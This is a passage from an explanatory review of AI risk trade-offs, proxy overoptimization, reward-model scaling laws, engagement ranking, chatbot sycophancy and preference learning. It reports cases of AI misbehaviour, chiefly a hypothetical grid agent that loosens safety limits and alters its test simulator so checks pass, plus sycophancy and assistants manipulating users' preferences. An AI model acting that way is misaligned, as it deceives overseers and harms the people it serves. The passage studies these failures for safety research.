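This result assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. But few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so Bostrom also tries diminishing returns. He uses η = 0.26, a typical figure in health economics for years of healthy life. At that value a person would refuse the coin flip, but the limit on acceptable risk falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40.

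The answer would change much more if people wanted only a limited number of years. In the survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the median person wanted to live to 120 if a pill kept them young. If years beyond 120 were worth nothing, a 30-year-old with 40 years left could gain at most 50, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 56%. Bostrom considers a stricter "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. On that view, the same person has almost nothing to gain from a longer life, though a better life might still justify some risk. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people undervalue extra years by associating old age with illness and loneliness. Even among hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

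Waiting can reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, but about one person in 40 dies during that year, so the two effects cancel out. At these rates, waiting is worthwhile only if the launch risk is above about 20%. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

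People would disagree about the date, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and poor people have less to lose. In Jones's formula with η = 2, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the average, so she would never switch the AI on. Someone who consumes half the average would value that year at 2.5 years of consumption and run the AI for more than 11 years. Jones's model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the rich, the average benefit would be smaller.

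Jones's and Bostrom's calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 96% of people so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years. Many people would reject that, and many think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths because it ends humanity's future. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

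### Growth without AI, and safer AI later

Jones's first model assumes that all growth stops when the AI does. Houlden instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. With almost logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, because people can get some of the benefit more slowly and without the risk.

Stopping growth may also be risky. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which a stagnant economy faces no danger. If dangerous technology already exists, growth can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making society rich enough to pay for safety. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 39% over 500 years, whereas ten years at 1% followed by complete safety adds up to less than 10%. In such a case, fast growth is safer, so even people who gain nothing from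 more consumption have a reason to prefer it.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI in an economy organised around growth makes existential risk more likely. They propose caps on resource use.

Society can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes AI carries a one-off 1% existential risk over the next ten years. If a life is worth $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He assumes spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With η = 2, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

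The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of GDP across ten million simulations with varied assumptions. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. These figures don't count benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

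A pause's value depends on how much it reduces risk. Houlden considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if returns to consumption diminish slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds a much better trade-off in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development continues at full speed, the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%. In Gan's alternative, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into further safety research. The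 chance of losing control falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Gan does not weigh the risk against the lost services, but Jones's figures allow a rough comparison. Even if people consumed only AI services, they would lose about eight months of consumption during the pause. If losing control meant extinction, cutting the risk by 67 percentage points would save an average of 27 years of life for someone with 40 years left. If each year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, that is worth about 160 years of consumption. The pause would be worthwhile across a wide range of η if safety research is productive enough to reduce the risk that much, which nobody has yet measured.

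## What happens when a system keeps optimizing past the point of benefit?

The society in Jones's model knows what it values and only has to decide how much risk to accept for more of it. An AI system usually pursues only a proxy, which may track its designers' true goal closely for ordinary outcomes but diverge from it for extreme ones. If the system optimizes the proxy hard enough, the true benefit rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

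Pursuing a sensible goal too far is a different problem from pursuing a wrong proxy. The AI agent that ordered 6,000 napkins for a Stockholm café had a sensible goal, since cafés need napkins. The surplus wasted money, but it didn't leave customers with fewer napkins. Pursuing a wrong proxy can do more harm, because it can damage what the proxy stands for.

### Leaving out something people value

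A proxy that is accurate about everything it measures can still fail because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that works for a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Only some of the attributes count toward its score.

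Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and wellbeing out of the proxy because diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, diversity and wellbeing both start at 7, and each pair moves together.

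| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the system improves things by the designers' own standards because it raises neglected attributes. Past the midpoint, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The last 0.14-point gain causes a loss of two points of diversity and wellbeing, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

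Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot's world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its score. This isn't always a disaster. Suppose a cup of tea and a cup of coffee are equally valuable and take the same resources to make. A robot that counts only tea will make no coffee, but the total value will be the same.

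Their second theorem gives conditions under which a loss is certain. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes true value below any given level. Diminishing returns and rising costs help create these conditions.

Suppose a person values two goods, x and y, which together cannot exceed 10 units. The value of each is 1 − e^(−amount), which levels off below 1. An even split gives a total value of 1.99 out of a possible 2. If a robot counts only x and drives y down to zero, the total falls to 1.00. If y can fall to −5, as it might if y measured health and people became ill, the robot raises x to 15 and the total falls to −146. Raising x from 10 to 15 added less than 0.00005. The levelling off makes the mistake worse because each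 unit the robot shifts from y to x adds less value, and removes more, than the unit before it.

The model assumes that the robot optimizes completely and can use any resource for its own purpose. Real goods don't always compete so directly, and designers can revise an objective when they notice what it omits. In the model, such revisions also prevent the loss if designers make them quickly enough and the robot doesn't waste resources.

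### A curve that rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the pattern in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its scores to improve a chatbot. Checking the results with people would have required a great many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, and could then score any new answer with both a proxy and the gold model.

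One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was a sponge, and the best of 100 was a tornado. The proxy model scored the tornado much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The scores follow a neat curve only when averaged over many questions.

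Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score, R, fits

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would otherwise write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve bends down.

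Multiplying out gives αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/(2β),

where the reward peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the reward is back to where it started. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Distance d | Number of answers n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

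With these values, a developer who picks the best of 22,000 answers does no better than one who picks the best of six.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was d(α − β ln d), which also rises to a peak and then falls. Larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores.

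Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison a proxy model learned from, it may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be 2 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

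The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out another source of error. People may prefer an answer that does them no good.

### What more data can buy

Later work finds the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Overoptimization can begin before a system has gone through its training data once.

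It is harder to predict how far a model can move from its original version before it overoptimizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes models trained without a penalty for moving away from the original. Every version overoptimized and failed to beat the baseline. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) moved steadily away without immediate collapse, but one with 2.8 billion overoptimized severely at a similar distance. A distance that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

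Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the problem as choosing the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, using a limited number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward is at most

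σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by less than 40%, from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, had it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, while growth in line with M accounted for only 57%. Plain ln M did almost as well as its square root, at 99.0%, so it is clear that returns diminish sharply but less clear which formula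 is right. For the two larger proxies, the square root predicted the results significantly better when the training labels had no errors.

The theory explains why more optimization eventually stops helping, but not how much harm it does, and that gap matters for deciding when to stop. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the theory's limit on the gain stays flat, whereas the curve that Gao and colleagues measured turns down. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* fills part of the gap by recounting a proof that, if the reward model has a fixed amount of error, best-of-n sampling overoptimizes when n is large. Aouad and colleagues have also yet to test their theory with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

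Researchers can see the peak in these experiments because a gold model grades every answer, but nobody has such a grader for what people value. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Designers can't write down everything they intend, and training never fully achieves even the written objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. Maier and colleagues think strong optimization could turn these gaps into a loss of human control.

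Their argument also implies that the limit is hard to choose. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, nobody can be sure that a particular limit falls short of it. A cautious limit can still be worthwhile if overshooting would do much more harm than stopping early. In narrow tasks where people can grade samples of the output as optimization increases, designers may see the grades begin to level off before they fall.

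### When greater capability makes things worse

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make it safe. In their model, the system knows its environment and picks the plan whose expected outcome scores highest on a proxy. Each outcome also has a true reward between −1 and 1, so the designer's own goal is bounded, but the system can still cause a catastrophe.

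Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first is an untrained humanoid with no information about the world or its designer's wishes. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the world keeps its present value. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen objective, which might lead it to rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They focus on cases where maximizing a random objective leads to a true reward near zero, far below the world's present value. They set a safety threshold between these two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

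They imagine an AI agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its objective is to reduce outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are now fewer outages, but there is a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

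Under certain assumptions, Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on the safety threshold t and on b, which is the average true reward from the best random objective plus half its standard deviation:

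D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Suppose t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, as it would be if about four outcomes in a million were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a thousand, the designer must supply at least 4,000 bits, which is easy. If a is one in a billion, she must supply at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so she would need over 13,000 times as many comparisons as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used.

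We divide by a because a good outcome is useless if the system can't reach it. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a billion, the designer has to identify roughly a billion good outcomes for at least one to be likely to be available. Marklund and colleagues think real requirements are far higher than in this example. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

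They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. In this version, a setting controls how strongly the system favours high-scoring plans over its harmless default behaviour. At zero, the system leaves the world at its present value. With slight pressure, even a proxy with very little information can tilt the system toward the better of several defaults that had looked equally good. With unlimited pressure, the system seeks out extreme outcomes, where the proxy is a poor guide. A limited amount of capability can therefore be better than either none or the maximum. The theorem guarantees only that some proxy and some amount of pressure improve on the default. It gives no method for finding them and no estimate of how large the improvement would be.

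The main result depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, so that evidence that a blackout is bad in one town would be no evidence that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still unrelated. The formula is the same, except that a becomes the greatest chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

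That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The grid runs much as it did last year" covers countless outcomes, and a capable system could bring about one of them in almost any environment. If a is 0.9, the designer needs to supply only about 4.4 bits. The theorem would then no longer imply that a safe objective is hard to specify, though this wouldn't prove that it is easy. The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether a system can achieve it, but engineers have built power grids so that keeping the lights on is easier than most alternatives.

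Capping the proxy does not by itself exempt a system from the theorem. When many plans reach the cap, the system in the model picks among their outcomes using an arbitrary list. The theorem would not cover a system that broke ties by leaving things alone. It also might not cover a system whose designers keep updating its objective, or one that stops learning before release, as many chatbots do. Marklund and colleagues leave the last two cases for later work.

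Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, list features that a model needs to test the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. For example, "human" and "harm" can't be basic ingredients of the model, and its world must contain things that a system could dismantle for resources. Marklund and colleagues' model attaches a reward directly to each outcome and has no physical world to dismantle. It can show how much information a designer would need if outcomes were unrelated, but not why a real system would disrupt the world. Kovarik and colleagues add that a model with all the necessary features may be too complicated to solve.

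### Feeds that rank for engagement

Social media companies have optimized a proxy, engagement, on a huge scale for years. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

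They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets.

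| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, the algorithm did slightly better than no ranking, and it made people a little happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, it did worse than no ranking, so the proxy diverged from what users said they wanted. Milli and colleagues compared only one level of optimization with none, so they can't say whether a weaker version of the algorithm would have done better.

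They also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by users' stated wishes. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Stated wishes are a proxy too, and optimizing for them might leave users with a narrower view of politics. However, the simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so it could not include many polite tweets from the other side even if users would have welcomed them.

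The lasting effects are unclear. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side right after reading the tweets the algorithm selected. But Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political sides over up to three months. Such an experiment could miss slower changes, such as writers learning to post angrier messages because the algorithm rewards them.

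### Flattery and long conversations

Chatbots can learn to please users in ways that harm them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear even when they were wrong or about to act rashly. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

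This case resembles the sponge riddle, with users' approval in place of the proxy model's score. It is weaker evidence that benefit peaks and then declines, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish measurements of how users' benefit varied with the strength of the new reward.

People may also return to a chatbot more often than is good for them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

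Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, after adjusting for their scores at the start. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), −0.05 for socializing (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5). But people chose how long to talk, and someone who became lonelier during the month may have turned to the chatbot for company. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which concern the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use.

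The randomized part of the trial is less alarming. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Yet for the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely than text users (by 0.03 points) and less dependent (by 0.11), with no significant difference in socializing. This comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

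Across all the groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

To trace a curve, researchers would have to vary the dose at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did something close to this over 20 daily sessions, by adjusting a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. This design can show whether people prefer moderate warmth to a lot of it, but their preference is only a proxy for whether the chatbot does them good.

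### A good goal pursued too far

An objective can lead a system to waste resources even if there is no error in what it measures. Suppose a hospital's AI system buys backup batteries, and having c of them is worth 1 − 1/c. Each battery uses money that would have done 0.0001 units of good elsewhere in the hospital. The net benefit is therefore 1 − 1/c − 0.0001c.

| Batteries | Value of backup power | Cost | Net benefit |
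|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.899 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1 | −0.0001 |

If a hospital AI system's objective counts backup power but not cost, buying another battery always raises its score, even though the hospital is no better off with 10,000 batteries than with one.

The net benefit rises, peaks and falls, much like the gold score in best-of-n sampling, so a falling total doesn't show which problem a system has unless someone also measures the target itself. Backup power kept improving in the hospital, whereas the chosen answers got worse in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis also applies to the hospital, because cost is a valued attribute that the objective leaves out. This omission is unusually easy to fix, since the hospital knows what batteries cost and can add the price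 to the objective or tell the system to stop at about 100. To correct a wrong proxy, designers have to know what it gets wrong, and they may learn that only after the system has exploited it.

Twitter's ranking may have had both problems. In Twitter's own tests, it made people spend more time on the site, but Milli and colleagues found that users valued the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations more than the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Much of the extra time may have been wasted. A daily limit on use would save some of it, but people would still like the political tweets the ranking showed them less than the newest tweets.

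## How should a system learn preferences that may be satiable?

The hospital could calculate how many batteries it needed. But for most of what people want, nobody has written down how much is enough, so a system has to learn it from their choices. Developers usually use a reward model for this.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

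P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. (This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β = 1.)

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores A at 0 and B at 1, but a person picked A. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, so its error, minus the logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. Swapping the two scores would cut the error to 0.31. Training makes small adjustments in this direction across thousands of comparisons.

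As with any utility function, only differences between scores matter. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the data determine those differences only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, so it provides no basis for comparing a poem with code. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a reward model will score both anyway, because it uses one network for every answer.

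The formula also treats how often people choose an answer as a sign of how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will pick an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula would give the two improvements the same value. In their example, one chatbot fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 points, while its rival gives slightly better answers to two other questions, worth 0.2 points each, so the rival wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies only on such choices can always find the model the developer would most prefer.

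One proposed remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new judgments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. But nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. That is reasonable for small sums, but for large ones it presupposes that money has no diminishing returns.

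### When an unlikely hypothesis decides

Better measurements don't show how people would value amounts that nobody has experienced. Suppose a system has watched a woman choose between amounts of some good, from 0 to 100 units. Under one hypothesis her utility is linear, so each unit adds 1 point no matter how many she has. Under the other, her utility from c units is min(c, 100), so units beyond 100 add nothing. Both hypotheses give every choice she has made the same probability, so if the system began with a 5% probability for the linear hypothesis, it will still have 5% after a million such choices.

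Now the system can give her 100 units for certain or a 1% chance of a million units, with nothing otherwise. The sure option scores 100 under both hypotheses. The gamble is worth 10,000 if her utility is linear and 1 if it is capped, so its average score is

0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 1 = 500.95.

The system takes the gamble, which will almost certainly leave her with nothing, even though it is 95% sure that the 100 units would fully satisfy her. It would decline only if it gave the linear hypothesis a probability below about 1%. If the prize were a billion units, that probability would have to be below about 1 in 100,000.

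*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) studies the same problem for a system that is unsure which ethical theory is right. One of its remedies is to choose the option with the highest median score. The gamble's median is 1 and the sure option's is 100, so the system takes the 100 units. Another remedy is a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. Dropping the top and bottom 5% removes the linear hypothesis's score, so the system again takes the sure option. But if that hypothesis had a probability of 6%, trimming would remove only part of its weight. The gamble's average would then rise to about 112, and the system would choose the gamble.

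A third remedy is to give each hypothesis votes in proportion to its probability. The sure option then wins by 95 to 5. But voting ignores how much is at stake. If the gamble had a 99.9% chance of a million units, the sure option would still score a tenth of a point higher under the capped hypothesis. It would therefore win the vote, despite the gamble's possible gain of nearly a million points. Choosing by the median has the same fault.

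Putting the hypotheses on a common scale is meant to take some account of the stakes. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a method that rescales each theory's scores so that they vary equally across the available options. With two options, this amounts to a vote, because the gap between them becomes the same size under both hypotheses. With more options, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the system could also destroy a million units that the woman needs, which both hypotheses score at −1,000,000. This extreme score accounts for nearly all the variation under both hypotheses, so rescaling hardly changes the size of one hypothesis's scores relative to the other's. The linear hypothesis again determines the choice, and the system goes back to the gamble.

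The system could also vary the weights by situation, perhaps giving the linear hypothesis less weight in unfamiliar situations. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a class of such methods can choose an option that is worse under every hypothesis when the weights differ between options. Suppose option A scores 150 under a linear hypothesis and 90 under a bounded one, while option B scores 200 and 95. B is better under both. But if the system judges A by the linear hypothesis and B by the bounded one, it compares 150 with 95 and picks A.

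### Asking first

These rules are all ways to choose sensibly without learning anything new about the woman. The system could instead ask whether she would rather have 100 units for certain or a 50% chance of 1,000. It would learn more about whether her utility is capped from this one question about unfamiliar amounts than from a million choices between familiar ones. The gamble is worth 500 to her if her utility is linear and 50 if it is capped. If she makes occasional mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, refusing the gamble would practically rule out linear utility, and accepting it would raise the probability of linear utility from 5% to about 89%.

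A refusal doesn't prove that she is satisfied with 100 units. She would also refuse if 1,000 units were worth 150 points to her, and her answer is little evidence of how she values a million. The system therefore has to ask again before moving well beyond what she has already considered. The wording of the question also matters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than its death rate, although the odds were identical. People may form a preference only when asked about it, so the question partly shapes their answer.

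A system can ask people about their preferences less often if it has learned why they want things. De Font-Reaulx (*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, 2025) is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen them near one. He infers this from other things the stranger presumably values, such as health. In the same way, a system could infer the value of a vaccination from how much it lowers the risk of flu.

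Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 points to a woman, and a first dose of vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, so that dose is worth 6 points. A second dose that would cut her risk only to 3.9% is worth 0.1 points. From these values, the system learns that her desire for more doses levels off, even if it never sees her refuse one.

This works well for things people want as a means to something else. It works less well for things they want for their own sake, such as more years of life or more happy people, because there is no further reason from which the system can infer where the want levels off. The method also has trouble with false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help a person smoke if they would stop once they knew the risks.

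### Wants that a system can change

Even a correct estimate of what people want can go out of date, because their wants change and a system can change them. A satiable preference gives the system an incentive to do so, because it can satisfy the preference either by providing more or by getting the person to want less. Suppose a woman wants 100 units of something, the system can provide only 60, and its score is the share of her want that it meets. It scores 60% if it provides all it can, but 100% if it also persuades her that 60 is enough.

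*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging healthy eating. It lets her eat badly, and she ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

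Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the system's actions can influence it. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, exposing him gives a higher total from the third step onward. A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust in the system later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it.

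Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they end up with | Allows any influence they later approve of |
| Those they have at the start | Can lock in views they might outgrow |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences |
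| Those at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that designers judge to be correct | Designers have to decide which set that is |
| All of them, with no change that any of them ranks below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Using a person's original preferences can make them miserable, even though it sounds safe. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but a system that goes by his original ambition will keep encouraging him.

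These are toy examples that assume the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change, so they prove only that each rule can fail. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single right answer. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without one.

### Wanting little because little is available

Circumstances can lower people's wants as effectively as persuasion. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable in which a fox decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, so deprived people may ask for little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats such adaptation as one reason not to align AI with the preferences that people's choices reveal.

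A system that learns satiable preferences from people's requests may mistake lack of access for satisfaction. Suppose a woman never asks for a doctor because none has ever come to her village. The system may conclude that she already has all the care she wants. Her neighbour, who has access to a good clinic and rarely needs it, makes just as few requests, but only the neighbour has enough care. Measuring their health might distinguish the two cases.

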